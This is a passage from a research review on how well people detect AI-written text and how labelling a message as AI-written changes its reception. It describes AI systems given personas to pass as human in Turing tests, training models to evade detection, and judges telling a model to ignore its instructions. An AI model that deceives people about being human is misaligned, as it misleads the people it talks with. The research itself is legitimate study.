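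A much larger dataset shows the same pattern for pictures. A 2024 survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked readers to judge whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or an AI, then to name their favourite. Among the 9,152 people who did both, 76.6% thought a person had made their favourite, while only 54.6% of other respondents thought so about the same pictures. After the same adjustments as for the poems, respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite. The link appeared for all 50 pictures and was about equally strong for AI and human ones, so it can't come only from people recognising famous paintings they love.

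### Does liking cause the belief, or the belief the liking?

The order of the questions rules out the simplest explanations. Poetry readers rated each poem before they named its source, so they could not have adjusted the rating to match their answer. The blog's readers judged all the pictures before choosing a favourite, so their choice could not have influenced their judgements. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Chamberlain and colleagues randomly varied the order for 65 people judging images, and the order made no difference.

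But as in the couple-therapy experiment, readers could have become suspicious before they gave a rating. The consent form for the poetry study mentioned perceptions of authorship, and after the first poem everyone knew a question about the source was coming. Asking for the rating first therefore can't show that readers decided how much they liked a poem before they guessed its source.

There is evidence that readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem affect how much they like it. In the poetry study, two other groups were told who wrote the poems, and those told it was a named poet rated them 0.81 points higher than those told it was an AI. Readers who saw no labels rated poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they attributed to an AI. Belief could therefore produce a gap of about that size, although the labels named famous poets, whose reputations may also have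 raised the ratings.

The evidence that liking a work leads people to call it human is less direct. In explanations from Porter and Machery's first experiment, people who mentioned merits such as beauty, soul or emotion answered "human" 90% of the time, compared with 7% for those who called a poem generic or soulless. But fewer than one explanation in ten mentioned merit. Among blog readers, the link between liking a picture and answering "human" was 24.8 percentage points for those with the lowest opinion of AI art and still 16.6 points for those with the highest. Readers with the highest opinion presumably had less reason to let a suspicion of AI reduce their enjoyment.

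Both effects could operate at once, and there may be other explanations. A reader who senses an intention behind a poem may both enjoy it more and credit it to a person. Some people may also just want their two answers to agree. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies people's pleasure while keeping the work the same. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human author, reminding them that it comes from something unrelated, such as a good mood, should weaken the link between enjoying a work and crediting it to a person.

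The habit that helped readers recognise GPT-2's weak jokes misled them about these poems. In the couple-therapy experiment, too, readers rated replies higher when they thought a therapist had written them.

Disliking AI in general did not prevent the mistake. Among the blog readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group thought a person had made it. Looking for technical errors didn't help either, although the organiser had already removed AI pictures with obvious defects. Among people who named this as their main strategy, the link between liking a picture and answering "human" was 23.4 percentage points, slightly above the overall figure.

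## Has detection become harder over time, and can people learn it?

Since 2023, people have become much worse at recognising AI systems told to pass as human. In one experiment, GPT-5's ordinary answers were also harder to recognise than GPT-4's. But detection has not always become harder, and in at least one case people spotted a newer model more easily than the one before it. Practice and daily use of AI seem to help some people, although the signs they learn can go out of date.

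### Why studies from different years are hard to compare

When accuracy differs between two studies, the model, its prompt (the instructions that tell it how to behave), the task and the judges have usually all changed. Two tests from 2023 show how much this can matter. Jannai and colleagues ran an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players recognised the bots 60% of the time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a test of up to five minutes that reused one of the game's prompts. Judges recognised GPT-4 with this prompt 79% of the time. The gap is probably due mainly to the extra time and the choice of bots, rather than to people getting better at detection within a year.

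Repeating one test while keeping part of it constant is more informative. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began this work at the University of California San Diego, have done this since 2023, with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA included in every round. ELIZA does not improve, so if judges had simply become more careless, they would also have mistaken it for a person more often.

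### Turing tests from 2023 to 2026

In the first round, volunteers on a public website exchanged messages with one hidden partner and then judged whether it was a person or a machine. Across 4,730 games, they judged ELIZA to be human 22% of the time, the most successful version of GPT-4 49.7% of the time, and real people 66% of the time.

For the second round, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) paid 500 people to play one five-minute game each. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50% and is the basis for the paper's title. But they took real people for human 67% of the time, significantly more often, so they still had a weak ability to tell the two apart.

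The third round was harder for the AI. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; results first released in 2025), each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time and had to choose the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. A later 15-minute version used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

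The table shows the main results. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages and, where judges had two partners, corrected because that paired format is easier.

| Round | AI system | AI taken for human | People taken for human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | ELIZA | 22% | 66% | 1.18 |
| | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 |
| 2024, one partner | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 1.21 |
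| | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.44 |
| | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 |
| 2025, two partners | ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| | GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |
| | GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| 15 minutes, two partners | ELIZA | 17% | 83% | 1.36 |
| | GPT-5, persona | 59% | 41% | −0.33 |

Judges recognised ELIZA about equally well throughout, so general carelessness can't explain why the best-disguised models became harder to detect. The change came from the newer models, their prompts, or both.

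GPT-4.5's negative d′ means that judges noticed a difference but misread it. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their idea of how people and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than many real people did. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but it may not be easier to detect. The researchers had chosen the persona partly because it worked well with GPT-4.5, and GPT-5's judges had three times as long to decide. Meta's Llama 3.1 was tested in both versions with the same persona, and its share of wins among online participants fell from 65% to 56%. That drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that the longer format or the new judges may partly explain GPT-5's lower score.

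### How much depended on the persona

The winning prompt told the model to act as a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The prompt without this persona included only the instruction to convince the judge in a Turing test and some background, such as recent news. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. GPT-4o, also without a persona, did no better than ELIZA. In an earlier test, where judges talked to one partner at a time, they judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

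Prompts mattered just as much in 2023, when GPT-4's success ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on the prompt. The best prompt described a casual, slightly sassy player with poor spelling and little knowledge of maths. In small comparisons, models usually did better when told to make more mistakes.

A change in conditions can easily look like progress, as the results for GPT-3.5 show. With the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 passed as human in four of 28 games in 2023 and in half of its games in 2024. Between the two tests, OpenAI updated the model, the researchers adjusted the prompt, and paid participants replaced volunteers recruited through social media.

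UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human but may not be able to work out how. This could be changing. In a Finnish test described below, researchers asked a model to write its own instructions for passing as human, and the instructions were good enough.

The comparison with real people was also somewhat uneven because they had no character to play. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds. The results without a persona are reassuring only about systems that nobody has tried to disguise, and a scammer can write a persona in a few minutes.

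### Do questions about feelings expose an AI?

Judges often assume that a machine will struggle with emotional or personal questions. In the 2025 round, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

In 2023, judges who tested their partner's humour or asked about human experiences were among the most successful. In 2024, those who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% across all games. But by 2025, such questions were among the least effective, as were questions about the weather. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told.

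Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind, which makes such experiences easy to imitate. That alone can't explain the change, since earlier models had also learned from such descriptions. The newer models may use them better. The judges also chose their own questions, so skilled judges may have favoured different ones in different years. An experiment that assigned questions at random could settle this.

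More specific questions may still help people detect simulated emotion. In a 2025 Turing test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A climber who asks about fear on a particular kind of route knows what the answer should include, whereas "Have you ever been afraid?" invites a general answer.

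### A test in Finnish

All of Jones and Bergen's tests were in English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people recruited through a Finnish university each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 by text. They could ask anything, with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

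In their final verdicts, 17 judges (47%) correctly identified the human, 16 (44%) chose the AI, and three (8%) were too unsure to count either way. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, but they did not. With so few people, though, the true accuracy among those who decided could be from about 35% to 67%. The researchers had told the model to match the length of the other person's answers, which removed length as a possible clue.

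Sixteen of the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They relied on it in 23 judgments and were right in only two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge asked what advice each partner would give their ten-year-old self, and took the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial verb to be the human's, rather than the one that recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18.

People who judged by memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a personal life did somewhat better, and were right slightly more often than wrong. The Finnish study classified what judges paid attention to, not what they asked, and many judges asked a personal question but decided by the grammar of the answer. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the 2025 result for English.

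### Imitating a particular person

An AI system that can pass as a stranger may not be able to pass as someone the judge knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who are you?* with the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two partners, one a friend or colleague and the other an impersonator. They built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages, and recruited 20 of the author's friends and colleagues as judges.

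In 13 of 20 rounds, judges chose the real author over the system. In another ten rounds, they compared the system with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and chose the system in seven. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the system may have been almost undetectable or fairly easy to detect.

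The game also keeps friends from using their best evidence, which is their shared history. It sets a neutral topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to prevent questions like what someone gave them for their birthday, so it tests only whether a system can copy someone's manner. Wellyanto and colleagues mention another project, based on a volunteer's ten-year message archive, in which current methods failed with people who knew the volunteer but did far better with strangers. This gives some support to the idea that a close friend's message is still harder to fake than a counsellor's.

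### The same reading test with GPT-4 and GPT-5

A chatbot with a persona is meant to deceive the judge, but most AI-written text is not. *Beyond pass or fail* offers the best comparison over time for such ordinary text. Its judges read a short story about a misunderstanding, a lie or an ironic remark, followed by one human and one AI explanation of what a character was thinking. They could not question anyone, although the paper's subtitle refers to the Turing test. Each of the 3,824 judges made one choice, with half looking for the AI's explanation and half for the human's.

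Corrected for the paired format, d′ fell from 0.96 with GPT-4 to 0.54 with GPT-5 among people looking for the AI, and from 0.78 to 0.19 among people looking for the human. The effect of the wording is odd, since identifying one answer also identifies the other. People may search for different signs depending on which source they are trying to identify.

GPT-5's answers were more like people's than GPT-4's were, but not by enough to explain the whole decline. A statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could identify the AI's answer 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, while GPT-5's were about the same length as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many judges kept treating length as a sign of AI, although it no longer helped them identify GPT-5's answers.

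The human answers in the GPT-5 series also came from a new group of people, which could explain part of the change. But GPT-5 was far more accurate than people when judging the same pairs, so the answers still contained usable signs. AI judges can also do fairly well with conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 could tell which of two dialogues was between humans about 78% of the time.

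### When a newer model is easier to spot

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found the opposite trend, although with much older models: two versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from both models. Some scenarios were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, and others had no moral stakes. New participants then read the answers and guessed the source of each, earning a small bonus for every correct guess.

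Participants were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% of the time when they came from the newer davinci-003. Different participants judged each version, but sampling error would not easily explain the gap. Those who judged the newer version were more accurate on moral scenarios than on neutral ones.

In dilemmas where someone had to cause harm personally, participants agreed with the newer version's answers more often than with people's. They did not reliably prefer the older version's answers to people's, so the newer version was not worse at the task. The newer version's choices also followed a more rigid pattern, approving of sacrifice when it was impersonal and rejecting it when it was personal. Garcia and colleagues suggest that training a model to give socially acceptable answers makes its answers less varied.

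A model can thus become both better and easier to recognise. Sensitivity (d′) depends on the average difference between two sets of messages on some feature, relative to the variation within each set. Suppose, with invented figures, that people use an average of two reassuring phrases per message, with a standard deviation of one. If an older model averages 2.5, a judge who counts these phrases has a d′ of 0.5. If readers like reassurance and the developer trains the next model to average 3.5, ratings may rise, but d′ will also rise, to 1.5. The formulaic comfort that readers rate highly could have this effect.

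But developers can train such a house style out of a model. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, had GPT-5 compare human and AI conversations from Jones and Bergen's tests and describe how they differed. They reduced its descriptions to 16 traits. Keeping replies brief and casual carried the most weight. They then trained other models to write dialogue that scored higher on a combination of these traits. When people chatted with two models side by side, they more often judged a model trained this way to be the more human-like one.

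That comparison didn't include any real people, so it doesn't show how often the trained models would pass as human. The training also made some traits more uniform across conversations, and a model that is always brief and casual may replace the old signs of AI with a new one. Emotional messages from an undisguised assistant might therefore become easier to recognise as AI, while those from a product designed to seem human become harder.

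### What a review of 30 studies adds

Ramos's review of 30 studies is the broadest recent summary. Seventeen studies reported no reliable ability to detect AI material, six reported some, and seven took no clear position. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 67% in the 17 studies and from 61% to 100% in the six.

The count of 17 to six is less decisive than it sounds, because it records what researchers concluded, and they did not all apply the same standard. The 17 include the study of voice clones by Barrington and colleagues, whose listeners did clearly better than chance by Ramos's own calculation. They also include a test of training plans for runners in which accuracy was 67%, but only six people took part, too few to rule out a real ability. At the other extreme, the 100% came from two expert poets.

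Ramos's review can't show whether detection has become harder, because it covers only work published in 2025 and 2026. It does show that poor detection is common across many kinds of material, from restaurant reviews to radiology reports. Ramos searched only one database, Scopus, and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 results, stopping when the last 100 had produced nothing suitable. Ramos did not average the studies' results because the studies differed so much.

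A permanent test would give a better answer, because researchers could watch both the models and the judges change. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that people could return to repeatedly, in which they and language models meet in small group chats and try to identify the humans. So far, only 17 people and 19 models have taken part.

### Can people learn to do better?

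Feedback appears to be the most promising form of training, because it corrects the mistaken rules people use. In the Czech experiment with GPT-4o texts, readers who learned after each pair whether they had been right became more accurate. The study of intelligence analysts found that training can also improve detection of AI-generated images. But brief training did not help listeners identify synthetic speech, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work on GPT-3 in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

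Practice without systematic training has had mixed results. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 round, people who had played more games were better at recognising both humans and machines, though people who were good at the game may also have been more likely to keep playing. In 2025, each participant judged only four rounds and received no feedback, and practice seemed to help online participants but not students.

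General familiarity with AI does not reliably predict how well people detect it. People who said they knew more about language models did better in 2023 but not in 2024. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowledge or chatbot use in their later tests. In *Beyond pass or fail*, frequent chatbot users had no advantage with GPT-4's answers. With GPT-5's, they were better at finding the AI's answer but not at finding the human one. When looking for the AI, they paid attention to punctuation and typing errors instead of length, so they had apparently updated their idea of how AI writes.

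The strongest evidence that experience helps comes from *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Russell et al., 2025). Its annotators, who used language models for writing every day, identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific signs in the text. Someone who regularly asks a model for drafts sees the same patterns hundreds of times and always knows the source. Most chatbot users don't get this practice, because they read answers for their content. It is unclear whether these skills would carry over to a short message of sympathy, which gives a reader much less text to examine.

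These findings don't prove that writing with AI every day makes people better at detecting it, since people who care about prose may both use the tools more and notice more. People will probably also need to update the skill as models change, because the judges who relied on length had learned a cue that worked for an earlier model.

Young children may be especially easy to fool. Ramos includes a study by Langer and colleagues in which 37 children aged six to ten judged images of objects, art and faces. On average they did no better than chance, and significantly worse than adults. The study was small and did not test emotional messages, so it can't show how children would judge a friendly chatbot.

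Evidence on whether age affects detection among adults is inconsistent. Older judges were less accurate in Jones and Bergen's 2024 round and in a study of photorealistic images that Ramos reviews, but age made no consistent difference in the 2025 and 15-minute tests. Shared knowledge may matter more than age. San Diego students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games, even though they could ask about campus life and current slang. Online participants picked it over a stranger in 76%.

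### When people accuse a human of being a machine

As people learn that AI can write convincingly, they may start to doubt human work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books, collected in February and March 2026. About 4% of the reviews included a complaint that an AI had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, but such complaints appeared in every category, including gardening and American history.

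At least two of these accusations were false, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer complained that a book "read like copied from ChatGPT". "AI-generated" seems to have become another way of calling prose generic or repetitive.

Other reviewers had better evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or pictures of the wrong plants. Of the 36 accusations that could be classified by their main reason, seven gave no evidence. Most accusations can't be checked, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate from the reviews. The study found no sign that suspected books ranked lower on the bestseller lists, but it did not measure other harm to their authors, such as damaged reputations.

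Accusations are more personal in conversation. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges mistook a third of the real people for machines, although those people were trying to prove they were human. One judge was 100% confident that a human partner was an AI because the replies were slow and the partner wouldn't say where they grew up. Someone who is upset may also reply slowly and avoid personal details, and could easily arouse the same suspicion.

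## What changes when people are told the source?

People usually rate a comforting message lower when they are told that an AI wrote it. But they often prefer the AI's wording, so in several experiments messages labelled as AI-written still scored at least as high as human ones. When people choose in advance who will reply, though, they tend to choose a human.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

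Crossing randomly assigned labels with the true source lets researchers measure two effects separately. One is the advantage of the AI's wording, meaning how much higher readers rate AI texts than human texts when both carry the same labels. The other is the label penalty. With equal numbers in the four groups, these two effects determine what happens when every label is true:

AI's lead under truthful labels = advantage of its wording − label penalty

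This holds even if the label hurts AI texts more than human ones.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers almost always keep the true source constant in label experiments, usually by showing only human-made items. Such a study can measure the label penalty, but not whether better wording would make up for it.

### Getting to know a fictional student

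Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, crossed source and label in a conversation rather than a reading task. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Each of the 492 students, aged 18 to 35, spent about 15 minutes exchanging typed answers with a partner of the same gender. Some answered small-talk questions, while others answered emotional ones, such as questions about their most treasured memory or what they value in a friendship.

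No partner was online. The researchers had collected the human answers from students in a laboratory, and in February 2024 they had asked Google's PaLM 2 to invent six students and answer for them. They did not ask for warmth or openness in their one-sentence prompt. Random pauses made the exchange seem live. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by picking one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped by increasing amounts.

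When everyone believed their partner was human, the AI's answers to the emotional questions produced more closeness than people's answers did (4.48 versus 3.85). In small talk, people's answers scored higher (4.33 versus 3.82), but that gap could be due to chance.

In a second study that ran at the same time, the researchers told another group, who answered only the emotional questions, that their partner was an AI. Averaged across actual human and AI partners, closeness was 3.72 when people were told their partner was an AI and 4.17 when they were told it was a human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI still felt about one point closer at the end than after the introductions, compared with 1.2 points for those who believed they were talking to a person.

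The paper's full title adds that the AI did better "only when labelled as human". The published averages are consistent with this, since they imply that both sources scored about 3.7 when labelled as AI. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's lead was not statistically significant, so the AI may have kept some of its lead under that label.

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's success to self-disclosure, which they measured with software that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life. The AI's answers scored 38.0 and the human answers 32.3, and participants felt closer to partners with higher scores. The researchers suggest that people hold back because a stranger might respond badly or misuse what they say, whereas an AI has no such reason to.

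This explanation is plausible but unproven. The comparison covers only six invented students and six real ones, who also differed in other ways, and nobody varied self-disclosure alone. Counting words also can't distinguish a genuine personal disclosure from a commonplace remark about friends and happiness.

Participants' own behaviour may explain part of the label penalty. They wrote about 182 words in total to partners they thought were AI and 198 to those they thought were human, and people who wrote more felt closer. Writing less may have made them feel less close, or they may have written less because they already felt distant. The difference is only about two words per answer. Even if writing more does create closeness, the correlation implies that the shorter answers account for roughly 0.1 of the 0.45-point drop.

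The AI label also changed what the answers meant. Every partner had a name, an age and a course of study, even when labelled as an AI. Participants who saw that label may have felt less close partly because they realised that a treasured memory was fiction, not something a fellow student had confided in them.

The researchers had also planned to measure trust, which is distinct from closeness, with a game played for real money. They dropped that measure because 47% of participants sent their partner the maximum amount, leaving too little variation to analyse.

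### How large is each effect?

In a second experiment, published in February 2026, Festor and colleagues made the label more prominent by showing it on every page, next to a picture of a person or a robot. Each of the 500 participants rated five pieces of advice about a possible breakup, labeled as either human or AI.

The researchers report the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the ratings' standard deviation. It is a different measure from d′. Readers rated GPT-4's advice higher in quality than people's advice (d = 0.53), but they rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI (d = 0.26). The wording therefore affected ratings about twice as much as the label, so readers would still have rated GPT-4's advice higher if every label had been true.

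Results differed for emotional empathy, measured by how much readers thought the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations" to the person seeking advice. GPT-4's wording had no reliable advantage on this measure, and an AI label lowered the ratings by d = 0.21. With truthful labels, the human advice would be rated higher.

In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label penalty was smaller and did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The researchers excluded about 31% of the original participants, who could not correctly recall what they had been told about the source. Even those who remembered may have paid little attention to the label while reading, because it didn't stay in view.

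Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that people still rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones when both were truthfully labelled, even when the human replies came from trained people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the second experiment, the human replies came from five online workers the researchers had picked for their compassion. In the third, they came from five volunteers at a crisis hotline in Toronto.

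Readers who didn't know the sources rated GPT-4's replies 0.65 points more compassionate than those of the selected writers, on a five-point scale. Among readers who saw truthful labels, the lead was 0.27. GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers was 0.83 without labels and 0.38 with them. Readers picked GPT-4's reply as the better one 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them.

The researchers never labeled a reply falsely, but how much the lead shrank gives a rough estimate of the label penalty. The table compares these results with those from the crossed experiments. All figures are in points on the original scales, calculated from the published averages.

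| Experiment and measure | Advantage of AI wording | Label penalty | AI's lead under truthful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment: quality (1–5) | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment: quality (1–5) | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment: emotional empathy (1–5) | No reliable difference | 0.33 | About −0.3 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, selected writers: compassion (1–5) | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
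| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, crisis volunteers: compassion (1–5) | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Kleinert and colleagues, emotional questions: closeness (1–9) | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.11 |

Separating the effect of the wording from the effect of the label explains some of the disagreement between studies. The label lowered ratings in every row, though not always significantly, and the AI came out ahead wherever its wording raised ratings by more than the label lowered them. The AI texts all date from early 2024 or before. If people like newer models' comforting messages even more, those messages should also get higher ratings when openly labelled, unless the label now lowers ratings more than it did.

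In a small study of therapy transcripts, labeling excerpts as AI-written lowered their ratings enough to reverse the ranking. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain asked 84 graduate students of clinical psychology to rate three excerpts from real therapy and three written by a version of ChatGPT. The AI excerpts scored higher without labels. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred the excerpts they thought a human had written, and when the researchers revealed the true sources, the human excerpts scored higher. But the students had just learned that the previous labels were false, which could have affected their final ratings. As future therapists, they may also have wanted their own profession to do well.

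### When the reply is about the reader's own life

Most of these participants judged comforting messages meant for someone else. In the 2024 paper *AI can help people feel heard*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California tested people who received the messages themselves. Participants described a complex situation in their own lives and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did, but they felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from AI.

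Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that when the labels were true, participants felt equally heard by the AI and human replies. The advantage of the AI's wording roughly offset the penalty for being labelled as AI. Later papers sometimes summarise this result less precisely, as people preferring the human replies once they know the source.

Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes a much larger project that tested only the effect of the label. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues published its nine experiments, with 6,282 participants, in 2025. Participants shared emotional experiences and received replies. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The pattern held for short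 and long replies, for different delays and for several models.

The researchers also instructed the AI to emphasise either understanding what the person felt, sharing the feeling, or caring about the person's wellbeing. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to how empathic replies seemed when they emphasised understanding. Replies that emphasised shared feeling or care seemed more empathic when labelled as human-written.

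In other experiments, participants could get a reply from an AI immediately or wait for one from a human. Many chose to wait, and Neuroscience News reports that people were willing to wait days or even weeks. Some chose to wait just to have a person read their story, even though they would get no reply.

These experiments show that people value the same words more when they think a person wrote them, and that they expect something from a human reader that an instant reply doesn't provide. Because an AI wrote every reply, the experiments can't show whether people who wait for a human are better comforted.

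### Choosing a human but rating the AI higher

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht let people choose the source and always labelled it truthfully. In the first three of four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Each time, they picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then rated it. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the first two studies.

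On average, people chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in the first three studies. In the fourth, which used participants' own experiences, they chose a human 58% of the time. The preference for humans was consistent, but about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI more often.

Yet participants rated the AI's replies higher than the human ones in all four studies. The gap was largest, at 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 points in the third, which used replies from crisis responders or from other writers selected for their empathy. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on the quality of the human writers.

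Participants saw only the replies they had chosen, and they may have chosen the AI in situations where they expected it to do well. Random assignment would have avoided this weakness in the ratings. Still, Wenger and colleagues' results point in the same direction as those from experiments that assigned the source at random.

The combination they call a paradox need not be one, because choosing a source and rating its reply are different decisions. Someone may value a clumsy note from a friend and still admit that a chatbot would have phrased it better. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron similarly suggests that people might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them well. In these studies, however, the humans were strangers, so even a stranger's reply had some appeal that its wording can't explain.

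### Two results without a penalty

Labelling a text as AI-written does not always change how people feel about it. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (Szczuka, Dubé and colleagues, 2026), 307 people read ten personal answers from a potential partner's dating profile. A language model had written all the answers, but some participants believed the partner was human and others believed it was an AI. The label had no significant effect on their intimate interest or how close they felt. How good and how human-like they found the answers did matter.

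That result doesn't rule out a modest penalty. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the two labels, a study of this size would detect a penalty of d = 0.25 only about 60% of the time. The penalties for closeness among the German students and for the quality of relationship advice were both about that size. Reading a profile in a mock matchmaking exercise also involves people less than sharing their own memories, so they may have cared less about who was on the other side.

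For *A funny companion*, Xiaohui Rao, Hanlin Wu and Zhenguang Cai recorded the brain activity of 57 Mandarin speakers while they read puns that supposedly came from either an AI companion or a human peer. Participants tried to guess each punchline before it appeared. They found the puns about equally funny whether they believed the source was the AI or the human. Bower and Steyvers had earlier found the same with labelled jokes.

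Participants' brain responses nevertheless differed depending on whether they thought a human or an AI was joking. An unexpected word normally produces a dip in voltage, called the N400, about 0.4 seconds later. Compared with ordinary sentences, puns deepened this dip by 1.31 microvolts when participants thought the joker was human, but by only 0.26 when they thought it was an AI. A later rise in voltage, between 1 and 1.8 seconds after the punchline, was 2.68 microvolts for the supposed AI and 0.27 for the supposed human.

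The researchers suggest that people put less effort into working out an AI's pun, perhaps because they expect an AI to make less sense, and then react more strongly when the joke works. But the later response also increases with surprise and novelty, so a stronger response doesn't necessarily mean that they enjoyed the joke more. The AI group had also chatted with a real chatbot for three minutes beforehand, which could have contributed to the difference.

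Such recordings can still reveal effects that ratings miss. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that a rating given afterwards can't show whether a label changed what people perceived or what they were willing to say. In the joke study, the label changed how people processed the jokes even though they reported no difference in funniness.

### Prejudice, or a reasonable view of care?

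One explanation for the label penalty is prejudice against machines. In a related tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, people prefer human judgment to a computer's even when the computer does as well. If this explanation is right, readers who mark down a good message because of its label are making a mistake.

The label may instead tell people something relevant about who, if anyone, is behind the sympathy. Perry argues that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows that the recipient matters to the person offering it. An AI's message provides no such evidence, however well written it is. Someone who feels less comforted after learning the source may be correcting a false impression that someone cared.

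Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, focus instead on how such messages make people feel, and argue that they could improve human welfare. From that perspective, the penalty has a downside even if it is reasonable, because a lonely person who discounts an AI's kind words gets less comfort from them.

A general prejudice against AI should lower people's opinion of anything labelled as AI, while a concern about care should lower it mainly where care matters. Several results fit the second pattern. Rubin and colleagues found a penalty for shared feeling and care but almost none for understanding, and the jokes labelled as AI were rated just as funny. Prejudice about quality makes it especially hard to explain why some people waited for a human just to read their story, since they expected no reply to judge. The lower ratings for emotional empathy in the breakup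 advice may not be a bias, because participants rated whether the author had similar feelings or experiences, and GPT-4 had never been through a breakup.

Other results suggest that AI labels also affect readers for reasons other than whether the author seems to care. In the same experiment, readers said they would be less satisfied with identical advice under an AI label, and satisfaction with advice has no obvious connection to whether its author cares. Care plays no part in judging whether a news headline is accurate, yet in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that 4,976 participants considered headlines less accurate under an AI label, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

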